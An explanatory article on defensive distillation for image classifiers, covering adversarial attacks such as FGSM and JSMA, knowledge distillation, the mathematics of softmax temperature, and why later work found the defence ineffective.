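# Defensive distillation: training a network on softened outputs at high softmax temperature

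## Adversarial examples and knowledge distillation

Defensive distillation is a method of training a neural network to make it more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The developer trains a first network on labelled data, records the probabilities it outputs for each training example, and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities. Both rounds of training use a raised softmax temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks that defeated it on every image they tried.

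The defence draws on research into attacks on image classifiers, and on knowledge distillation, which engineers devised to make large models cheaper to run.

### Classifiers and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. Most experiments on defensive distillation use images, and the simplest use MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network receives each image as a list x of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. It passes the list through several layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce ten class scores, one for each digit. These scores are called logits and written z = Z(x). The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten. This gives the probabilities F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), which are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the digit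 with the highest probability.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

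An attacker can use the same calculation with the weights held fixed to find how fast the loss, a logit, or a probability would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. These rates, one per pixel, make up the gradient with respect to the input.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) show how useful this gradient is on a toy network with two inputs. They trained the network to compute the logical AND of its rounded inputs, so it should output 1 only when both inputs round to 1. For the input (1, 0.37) it gave 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. For (1, 0.43) it gave 0.95, although the correct answer is still 0 because 0.43 also rounds down. The derivative of the output is small for almost all inputs but has a sharp spike near this point, so anyone who can compute it can find where a small change in the input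 will greatly change the output.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and changed them so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration as ostriches. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define adversarial examples as having to resemble valid inputs to a human. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because anyone can make a classifier fail by painting over the picture.

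Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that the images were hardly readable, a classifier still got about half of them right. Their adversarial changes were more than ten times smaller and brought accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples therefore lie close to ordinary images but occupy little of the space around them, so an attacker needs some guide to the right direction.

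In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network predict one particular wrong class, for instance to classify a 7 as a 2. An untargeted attack is easier to carry out because any wrong class counts as a success.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Papernot and colleagues list several intermediate cases in the paper with the toy network, including an attacker who has data like the training data but does not know the architecture.

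Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, so the distinction between white-box and black-box access is less firm than it looks. Szegedy and colleagues tested this transfer by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on them. Adversarial examples made for one network, with the smallest change that worked, fooled a network of a different shape trained on the same half 26.2% of the time. On a network trained on the other half, the rate was only 5.9%, against about 2% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes by roughly half, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the new size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images.

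An attacker without access to the target model can exploit this by training their own model and attacking that instead. Carlini and Wagner cite this attack as a reason to assume white-box access when evaluating a defence.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a definition, and researchers on adversarial examples mostly use three distances between the original image and the altered one.

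- The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. Turning five grey pixels white gives a distance of 5.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each.
- The L-infinity distance (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1.

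The choice of distance metric matters. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a small change in L∞ but the largest possible in L0. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three metrics matches human perception perfectly, and that the original case for defensive distillation rested mainly on L0. A defence that holds up under one metric may fail under another, so they designed an attack for each.

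### How the early attacks choose a change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem. They wanted the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that makes the network output a chosen class l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve directly, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and gives an optimiser no slope to descend. They minimised a sum instead:

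c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes. The second is the training loss with l in place of the correct label, and it falls smoothly as the network's probability for l rises. L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation algorithm, minimises the sum, and an outer search over the constant c looks for the value that yields the closest adversarial example. The attack is named after the algorithm. It finds changes that are very hard to see, but requires a long computation for each image.

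Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up some of that precision for speed. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label, so the step raises the loss on the correct label. For a targeted attack, one instead computes the step from the loss on the desired class and subtracts it. No pixel changes by more than ε, which makes this an L∞ attack.

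The fast gradient sign method works because many tiny changes add up. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they used a much larger ε of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method does not search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification.

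The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) instead changes a few pixels by a large amount. Papernot and colleagues introduced it in the paper that contains the toy AND network. The attack first computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel. It uses these to build a saliency map, which scores pixels by how much brightening them would raise the target class's output and lower the combined output of the other classes. Few single pixels do both, so the attack scores pairs, in which one pixel can offset a small unwanted effect of the other. It sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

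With that limit at 14.5% of the image, Papernot and colleagues succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The changes are visible as specks. Paid volunteers still named about 90% of the digits correctly when no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for untouched images. The attack's designers took the derivatives at the logits because the softmax made the derivatives of the probabilities too extreme to be informative, and this choice turned out to matter later.

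All three attacks follow gradients. L-BFGS takes many small steps down a slope, the fast gradient sign method takes one step, and JSMA ranks pixels by their derivatives. In the paper that introduced defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as repeatedly estimating how sensitive the network is to each part of the input, then using the estimate to select a change. They reasoned that smaller gradients mean a safer network. But an attack can stall merely because the gradient at the starting image is zero or too small for the computer to represent, and an adversarial example may then lie just as close to that image as before.

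### Knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress large models. Large networks, and groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, tend to be more accurate than a single small network, but they are slow and expensive to run for many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed training the large model first, then transferring what it had learned to a small one for deployment. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed groups of models this way in 2006, by training a small model to match the large one's logits. The term "knowledge distillation" came from Hinton and colleagues, according to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the subject.

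The large model is called the teacher network, and the small one is the distilled network, or student. In ordinary training, each image has a hard label, which gives only the correct class. In distillation, the student learns from soft labels, which are the full probability vectors the teacher outputs.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the difference between hard and soft labels with a handwritten digit to which a network gives a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. The digit might be a badly written 7 with little top stroke. Its hard label puts 1 on the class 7 and 0 on everything else, so training pushes the network towards complete certainty about an ambiguous image and treats a 1 as no better a guess than an 8. The soft label keeps the 0.4 for the class 1, so a student network trained on it learns that the image is probably a 7 but looks a good deal like a 1. Over many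 such images, the student also learns that 7s and 1s have shapes in common.

A good teacher is nearly certain about most digits, so the useful information is in the ratios between very small probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one handwritten 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 these probabilities might be reversed. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but probabilities so close to zero have almost no influence on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore made the probabilities more even by dividing the logits by a constant, the softmax temperature, before applying the softmax.

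In their MNIST experiments, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain from distillation, because the large network was trained with two techniques against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely to do well on new data) and the small network with 146 errors was trained with none. Still, the soft labels transferred most of the benefit of those techniques to the small network.

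In a further experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the student. After they corrected a single parameter, the student's bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Earlier work used distillation to save computation. In defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues kept the transfer of soft labels but gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, because the aim was "resilience instead of compression". They expected a network that had learned how classes resemble one another to fit its training images less tightly and change its output more gradually around them, which would leave an attacker with smaller gradients to follow.

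## What softmax temperature does

For N classes with logits z₁ to z_N and a softmax temperature T, which can be any positive number, the probability of class i is

F_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(a) is e to the power of a and the sum runs over all N classes. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Because T appears only as a divisor of the logits, softmax(z, T) = softmax(z/T, 1), an identity that Carlini and Wagner use in their analysis of the defence. Raising the temperature to 20 has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as keeping it at 1 and shrinking every logit to a twentieth of its size.

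Only the gaps between logits matter. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum and leaves

F_i / F_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

so adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, and a higher temperature pulls the ratio of any two probabilities towards 1. Take a network with three classes and logits of 10, 6 and 2 for some image. Its probabilities depend on the temperature as follows.

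| T | Class with logit 10 | Class with logit 6 | Class with logit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.606 | 0.272 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.320 |

The first class is about 55 times as probable as the second at T = 1, but only 1.2 times as probable at T = 20.

As T goes to 0, the gaps between logits, divided by T, grow without limit, so the probability of the class with the highest logit goes to 1. As T goes to infinity, every z_i / T goes to 0 and every exponential goes to 1, so each class's probability goes to 1/N. Papernot and colleagues observed the probabilities evening out at higher temperatures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The highest probability their network gave to any class averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. A completely even distribution would give each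 class 0.10.

For any fixed set of unequal logits, the entropy of the probabilities rises with T between the two limits, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Entropy, −Σ F_i log F_i, is the standard measure of a probability distribution's uncertainty. In the example, it is 0.093 at T = 1 and 1.085 at T = 20, and the maximum for three classes is 1.099.

The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the probability that a system is in a given state falls exponentially with the state's energy divided by the temperature. The softmax has the same form if each class is treated as a state whose energy is the negative of its logit. A cold system stays in its lowest-energy state, while a very hot one is almost equally likely to be in any state.

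### How strongly the probabilities respond to the logits

The early attacks follow derivatives, so the case for defensive distillation depends on what T does to them. Write S for the sum in the denominator, so that F_i = exp(z_i/T) / S. Increasing logit k raises S at the rate exp(z_k/T) / T. If k is the same class as i, it also raises the numerator, at the rate exp(z_i/T) / T. The quotient rule combines the two effects:

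∂F_i/∂z_k = (1/T) · F_i · (1[i=k] − F_k)

The symbol 1[i=k] equals 1 when i and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. A class's probability therefore rises with its own logit and falls when any other logit rises.

An attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects all the logits at once. By the chain rule, the derivative of F_i with respect to pixel x_j is

∂F_i/∂x_j = (F_i / T) · (∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l F_l · ∂z_l/∂x_j)

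Papernot and colleagues derived an equivalent formula and concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the size of all these derivatives. This holds once T is large compared with the gaps between the logits, because the probabilities are then close to 1/N. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is then close to (N − 1) / (N²T), which shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

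The conclusion can fail at lower temperatures. In the worked example, the derivative of the top class's probability with respect to its own logit rises from 0.018 at T = 1 to 0.048 at T = 5, then falls to 0.012 at T = 20 and 0.002 at T = 100. For the class with the lowest logit, the same derivative is about thirty times larger at T = 20 than at T = 1. At T = 1 the softmax output is so close to certainty that small changes in the logits hardly affect it, and raising T somewhat makes it more responsive. A derivative can therefore be small because T is very large or because the gaps between logits are very large compared with T.

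The formula compares one finished network at two temperatures, with the logits held fixed. This is a serious restriction, because training at T = 20 produces a different network from training at T = 1, and training can enlarge the logits to offset the division by T. The factor 1/T also becomes 1 when T returns to 1, so the formula gives no reason to expect small derivatives then. Papernot and colleagues argued that the weights would retain the low sensitivity, but they called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

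### The gradient of the soft-label loss

In distillation, the student's training loss compares two sets of probabilities. Let v be the teacher's logits for an image and z the student's. The soft label is p = softmax(v, T), and the student's output is q = softmax(z, T). The loss is the cross-entropy

C = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

which is smallest when q equals p. The logarithm of q_i is z_i/T minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and the p_i add up to 1, so the loss can also be written as

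C = −Σ_i p_i z_i / T + log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Differentiating with respect to logit i gives −p_i/T from the first term and q_i/T from the second. The gradient is therefore

∂C/∂z_i = (1/T) · (q_i − p_i)

Training raises the student's logit for a class when its probability is below the teacher's and lowers it when it is above.

Hinton and colleagues worked out what this gradient becomes at high temperature. When a is small, exp(a) is approximately 1 + a. If T is large compared with all the logits, then

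q_i ≈ (1 + z_i/T) / (N + Σ_j z_j/T)

and p_i has the same form with v in place of z. Suppose also that the logits of each network average zero for each image. The sums in the denominators then vanish, q_i − p_i is approximately (z_i − v_i) / (NT), and the gradient becomes

∂C/∂z_i ≈ (z_i − v_i) / (NT²)

Apart from the constant factor, this is the gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)², half the squared difference between the two logits. High-temperature distillation therefore approaches the logit matching of Caruana and his collaborators. The zero-average condition is needed because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output. If every student logit were 3 higher than the teacher's, the two networks' probabilities would be identical, but the squared difference would not be zero.

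In the worked example, the approximation is close at T = 20 but useless at T = 1. Subtracting their mean turns the teacher's logits of 10, 6 and 2 into 4, 0 and −4. A student that has learned nothing has three logits of 0 and gives each class a probability of one third. At T = 20, the exact gradient for the first class is −0.00342 and the approximation gives −0.00333. At T = 1, the exact gradient is −0.65 and the approximation gives −1.33.

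At low temperature, distillation largely ignores classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability. Suppose one of the student's logits is off by 2 and the rest match the teacher's. At T = 1, the gradient is about 49 times as large if the student's logit is 8 and the teacher's is 10 as it is if the student's is 4 and the teacher's is 2. At T = 20, it is only about 1.2 times as large, so training corrects both errors at nearly the same rate.

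Whether this evenness helps the student depends on what the low logits contain. Hinton and colleagues noted that training hardly constrains the teacher's most negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also carry useful information about how classes resemble one another. On MNIST, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. Hinton and colleagues took this as strong evidence that a student too small to learn everything the teacher knows can benefit from ignoring the most negative logits.

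### Why the loss needs a factor of T²

Developers often train a student on the correct labels as well as the teacher's soft labels. Hinton and colleagues did this with a weighted average of two losses, which can be written as

L = (1 − λ) · C_hard + λ · T² · C_soft

C_soft is the loss above, computed at temperature T. C_hard is the cross-entropy with the hard label, computed from the same student logits at temperature 1. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two losses. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave C_hard considerably less weight than C_soft.

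The factor T² compensates for the soft-label gradient shrinking as the temperature rises. For the student that has learned nothing, the hard-label gradient on the correct class's logit is 1/3 − 1, or −0.67, at any distillation temperature. The soft-label gradient on the same logit is −0.0034 at T = 20 and −0.00013 at T = 100. Without a correction, the hard labels would outweigh the soft ones by a factor of nearly 200 at T = 20, and by about 25 times more at T = 100. Multiplying by T² gives soft-label gradients of −1.37 and −1.34, so the developer can try several temperatures without changing the balance between the two kinds of label.

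In defensive distillation as Papernot and colleagues describe it, the student learns only from soft labels, so there is no balance between soft-label and hard-label losses to preserve. The smaller gradient at high temperature only makes the training steps smaller, unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate.

### Temperature never changes the winning class

Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature preserves their order, as do exponentiating the results and dividing by the shared denominator. The class with the highest logit therefore has the highest probability at every temperature. In the example, the first class has the highest probability at both T = 1 (0.982) and T = 100 (0.347).

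Changing the temperature of a trained network does not change which class scores highest for any input, including any altered version of an image. Papernot and colleagues measure a network's robustness by the average size of the smallest input change that alters its classification. That size depends only on which class scores highest for the image and its altered versions, so changing the temperature cannot affect it.

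The top two logits in the example are 4 apart. Suppose that altering the image in the most effective direction narrows this gap by 2 for each unit of L2 distance. The attacker must then move the image a distance of 2 to close the gap. At T = 20, the gap between the scaled logits and the rate at which it narrows are both twenty times smaller, at 0.2 and 0.1 per unit, so the adversarial example is still at a distance of 2.

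Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes the predicted class, even if the temperature varies from image to image. Calibration researchers rely on this property, and *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) includes a short proof of it. Mattei and Loureiro prove a converse for linear adjustments, which replace the logits z with Wz + b for some fixed matrix W and vector b. The only such adjustments that never change the predicted class multiply all the logits by one positive constant and possibly add the same amount to each, which has no effect on the softmax output.

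If defensive distillation makes a network more robust, the improvement must come from the weights learned at high temperature. Smaller derivatives are not sufficient evidence of greater robustness, because a change of scale can shrink them without moving any decision boundary.

### Where temperature enters defensive distillation

The developer sets the temperature at three points, and the choice does something different at each.

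1. **Training the teacher and computing the soft labels.** Both use the high temperature T. Hinton and colleagues instead describe raising the temperature of the large model until its outputs are soft enough. Raising T on a finished network always makes its probabilities more even. Training the teacher at T does not guarantee soft labels, because its logits can grow during training.
2. **Training the student.** The student's softmax uses the same T as the labels. If the teacher's logits are 10, 6 and 2, the labels at T = 20 are about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. A student that reproduces them exactly at T = 20 must have logits with the same gaps as the teacher's. A student trained on the same labels at T = 1 would need gaps only a twentieth as wide, for instance with logits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.
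3. **Using the student.** The developer sets T back to 1. The student trained at T = 20 now outputs 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, although it never saw a label anywhere near that confident. The one trained at T = 1 would still output 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

The soft labels therefore do not make the finished network's predictions uncertain. Both students choose the same class, but their logits differ in scale by a factor of 20, as do the derivatives of those logits with respect to the pixels.

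Someone who sees only a model's probabilities can still soften them by recomputing them at a higher temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that the logarithms of the probabilities can replace the logits in this calculation.

### Label smoothing and calibration

Label smoothing also trains a network on softened labels, but without a teacher. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, give the formula for K classes as

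y_k' = y_k · (1 − α) + α/K

where y_k is the hard label's entry for class k and α sets the amount of smoothing. With three classes and α = 0.9, the label becomes 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The teacher's soft label at T = 20 is almost as even, at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, but it still ranks the second class above the third. Smoothing treats all wrong classes alike and gives every image of a class the same label. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) describes an exact overlap between the methods, crediting it to Yuan and colleagues: distillation with a mixture of hard and soft labels reduces to label smoothing when T = 1 and the teacher gives every class the same probability.

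Label smoothing can remove the information that distillation is meant to transfer. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, and another with label smoothing. The smoothed teacher had a slightly lower test error (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher one (0.91% against 0.74%). They argue that smoothing pushes all images of a class to be equally far from every other class, so the teacher's logits no longer show which 2s look like 3s. However, *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reported later experiments on image classification and machine translation and concluded that the two techniques are generally compatible, except on datasets with many classes or very uneven numbers of examples per class.

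Calibration uses the same temperature formula for a different purpose. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large networks of the time were often overconfident, and corrected this by temperature scaling. The researchers trained each network at T = 1, froze its weights, and then chose the T that gave the lowest cross-entropy on separate validation data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26%.

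Temperature scaling trains the network at T = 1 and adjusts T afterward, whereas defensive distillation trains at a high T and then sets it to 1. The temperatures used in temperature scaling are also usually much lower. Müller and colleagues, for example, needed a temperature of only 1.9 to calibrate a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100. Because temperature scaling does not change the weights, it affects neither the network's accuracy nor the distance to its nearest adversarial examples.

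## How a network is defensively distilled, and why it was expected to help

Setting the temperature back to 1 does not change the weights, so any protection from defensive distillation must come from how the developer trains the network. Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that barely altered the architecture, preserved accuracy, did not slow the network down in use, and worked for inputs fairly close to legitimate ones. They cared less about inputs far from the training data, because people can easily spot them. Their requirements ruled out several earlier proposals. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would make a network fit even its training data poorly. Penalties on large input gradients, and a type of unit called a radial basis function, made networks train less well.

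### The procedure

The developer chooses a temperature T above 1 and then takes four steps.

1. Train the teacher network on the training images and their hard labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the trained teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as that image's soft label. The developer can then discard the teacher.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images and their soft labels, again at temperature T. This is the distilled network.
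4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new inputs.

Papernot and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 100 and settled on 20 for MNIST. They advised developers to find a good value by experiment.

Defensive distillation trains the student only on the teacher's training images, whereas Hinton and colleagues' original method can also use a separate set of images, even unlabelled ones.

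The main added computation is a second training run. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network for 50 passes over 60,000 images in batches of 128, or about 23,000 weight updates. Distillation doubles that number and adds one pass of the teacher over the training images to compute the labels. In use, the distilled network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one. The developer also does not have to generate adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, considered this the method's most appealing feature, because a defence trained on the output of particular attacks may work only against those attacks.

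The method needs a model that outputs probabilities from a softmax or a similar function with a temperature. Papernot and colleagues left other models to future research, along with tasks other than classification, which would need a replacement for the probability vectors.

### The two training losses

Let p_i(x) be the probability that the teacher gives to class i for image x, and q_i(x) the student's probability, both at temperature T. For n training images, the teacher's loss is

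C_teacher = −(1/n) Σ_x Σ_i y_i(x) · log p_i(x)

where y_i(x) is the hard label's entry for class i. That entry is 1 for the correct class, t, and 0 for every other class, so only one term of the inner sum survives:

C_teacher = −(1/n) Σ_x log p_t(x)

The student's loss has the teacher's probabilities in place of the hard labels:

C_student = −(1/n) Σ_x Σ_i p_i(x) · log q_i(x)

A softmax never outputs exactly 0, so here every class contributes to the sum. In their May 2016 talk presenting the method, Papernot and colleagues gave this contrast as one of two intuitions behind the defence.

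With a hard label, the loss also keeps falling toward 0 as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, but it never reaches 0, so the network can always lower it by becoming more certain. With a soft label of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, the loss has a minimum equal to the label's entropy, about 1.09. The student reaches it when its probabilities equal the label, which happens at finite logits.

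### Small gradients and the distance to the boundary

The other intuition in the talk was that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. Since the known attacks relied on steep gradients, a network whose output changes gradually around each image should force the attacker to alter the image more.

However, Papernot and colleagues' measure of robustness, the average distance to the nearest misclassified version of an image, does not involve gradients. Small gradients imply a large distance only if the output stays flat for some way around the image, and it may instead be flat at the image and drop sharply further out. Take a classifier with two classes that gives the first class the probability

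1 / (1 + exp(−k·d))

where d is the input's distance from the decision boundary and k sets how abruptly the output changes there. For an input at distance 1, the size of the gradient is 0.20 when k = 1, 0.00045 when k = 10, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴² when k = 100. The most abrupt of the three classifiers has by far the smallest gradient, yet the boundary is equally close in all three.

Double backpropagation adds a penalty on input gradients to the training loss. Papernot and colleagues argued that it does not solve the problem of adversarial examples because it constrains a network only very near the training examples. Their own evidence that distillation smooths a network has the same limitation, since it consists of gradients at individual test images.

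### Sensitivity during training and in use

For fixed logits, a high enough temperature makes all the derivatives of the probabilities small. Papernot and colleagues therefore expected training at high temperature to yield a less sensitive network.

But the logits can change during training. The last layer computes them as weighted sums plus constants, so multiplying its weights and constants by T makes every logit T times larger, which exactly cancels the division by T in the softmax. Every network at temperature 1 therefore has a counterpart at temperature T with the same architecture, probabilities, loss and derivatives with respect to the input. Raising the temperature does not rule out any function that the network could have learned before.

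Training also pushes the teacher's logits to scale up, because the loss falls as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. To give the correct class a probability of 0.99 when two other classes share the rest equally, its logit must be 5.3 above theirs at T = 1 and 106 above theirs at T = 20. Small initial weights, too few training steps or a penalty on large weights could limit this growth. Carlini and Wagner later found that the logits of distilled networks grew roughly in proportion to T.

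Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to persist when the temperature was returned to 1, because the reset leaves the weights unchanged and only makes the probabilities more extreme, without changing the order of the classes. Both points are correct, but they do not imply that sensitivity stays low, because the derivatives depend on the temperature as well as the weights. Papernot and colleagues wrote that their explanation matched the experiments, in which distilled networks had far smaller gradients, but they left the formal analysis for later.

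### Soft labels and overconfidence

Papernot and colleagues gave a reason for using soft labels that does not depend on gradients. They argued that hard labels make a network overconfident about images with features of more than one class, and that soft labels prevent this kind of overfitting.

Reducing overfitting would help if overfitting causes adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner connect this hope to an early view that neural networks are highly non-linear and have "blind spots" where adversarial examples lie, which less overfitting might remove. They think the evidence favours Goodfellow and colleagues' rival explanation, that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly around each input. If so, there is little reason to expect soft labels to help. Papernot and colleagues cited Goodfellow and colleagues for the view that adversarial examples are not a traditional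 overfitting problem, and gave this as their reason for not comparing distillation with standard remedies for overfitting. That view is hard to reconcile with their claim that soft labels protect a network by preventing overfitting.

A deeper difficulty comes from the student's loss. For each image, the cross-entropy splits into two parts, as Papernot and colleagues point out:

−Σ_i p_i log q_i = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

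H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the student cannot affect. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is 0 only when the two are equal. The ideal student therefore reproduces the teacher's output on every training image. Since the two networks have the same architecture, a student with the teacher's exact weights would achieve the minimum, and it would have all the teacher's adversarial examples. The teacher is an ordinary network trained on hard labels, with the overconfidence that soft labels are supposed to correct.

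Any gain in robustness must therefore come from differences between the student and the teacher. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal training procedure would make the two converge, and give two reasons why real training does not. The student sees only a finite number of images, so its loss does not constrain its behavior between them. The loss is also non-convex in the weights, so training finds only an approximate solution.

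Hinton and colleagues noted that a small student typically cannot match its soft labels exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. According to the review of earlier work in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020), a student the same size as its teacher can equal or exceed the teacher's accuracy. But higher accuracy on ordinary images does not show that adversarial examples are further away, and nothing in the soft-label loss pushes the student's boundaries away from the images. Papernot and colleagues warned against training for too long, because the input gradients grew again once a network began to overfit. The small gradients may therefore depend on when the developer stops training, and not only on the loss.

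The finished network is still confident in its predictions. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence in its predictions over the test set, counting wrong predictions as 0. This average rose from 71.85% for distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network distilled at T = 20 classified 81.39% of the images correctly, its average confidence in its correct predictions was above 99%. Papernot and colleagues counted the increase as a benefit, although they had objected that hard labels make networks overconfident. The two positions are compatible if soft labels teach the network when to be confident, but the average doesn't show whether they do, because it leaves out the network's confidence in its wrong predictions.

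### The comparison with smoothed labels

Papernot and colleagues tested whether the teacher's information about classes mattered by replacing its probabilities with fixed numbers. For N classes, they set the label to 0.9 for the correct class and 1/(10N) for each of the others, which is 0.01 on MNIST. This is a form of label smoothing. (They called these labels "soft labels", a term that here always means a teacher's outputs.)

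They then attacked the resulting MNIST network with the version of JSMA they used on their distilled networks. The attack succeeded 86.00% of the time, compared with less than 1% against a distilled network and about 96% against an undefended one. Papernot and colleagues attributed the difference to the relative information between classes in a teacher's probabilities, which fixed labels lack.

The comparison does not establish this, because the two networks seem to have differed in temperature as well as in labels. Papernot and colleagues do not mention raising the temperature for the smoothed labels. At T = 1, the loss on such labels is lowest when the correct class's logit is about 4.5 above the others, since the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.01 is 4.5. With that gap, changes in the input still noticeably affect the softmax output, so the attack has usable gradients. At T = 100, the same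 labels would require a gap of 450, and resetting T to 1 would then leave the gradients of the probabilities close to zero.

Their other results also suggest that the benefit came from temperature. Distillation at T = 1 left the attack succeeding 91% of the time on MNIST, so a teacher's labels without a raised temperature did no better than smoothed labels. This isn't decisive, because a confident teacher's labels at T = 1 are nearly hard and convey little about the other classes. Training one network on smoothed labels and another on a teacher's labels, both at T = 100, would have distinguished the effect of temperature from that of the teacher's labels.

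David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow obtained better results with smoothing. They tested it after seeing an early draft of the distillation paper and found that it gave some resistance to the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing might be enough against a single-step attack that needs little computation, but not against a stronger attack that takes many steps.

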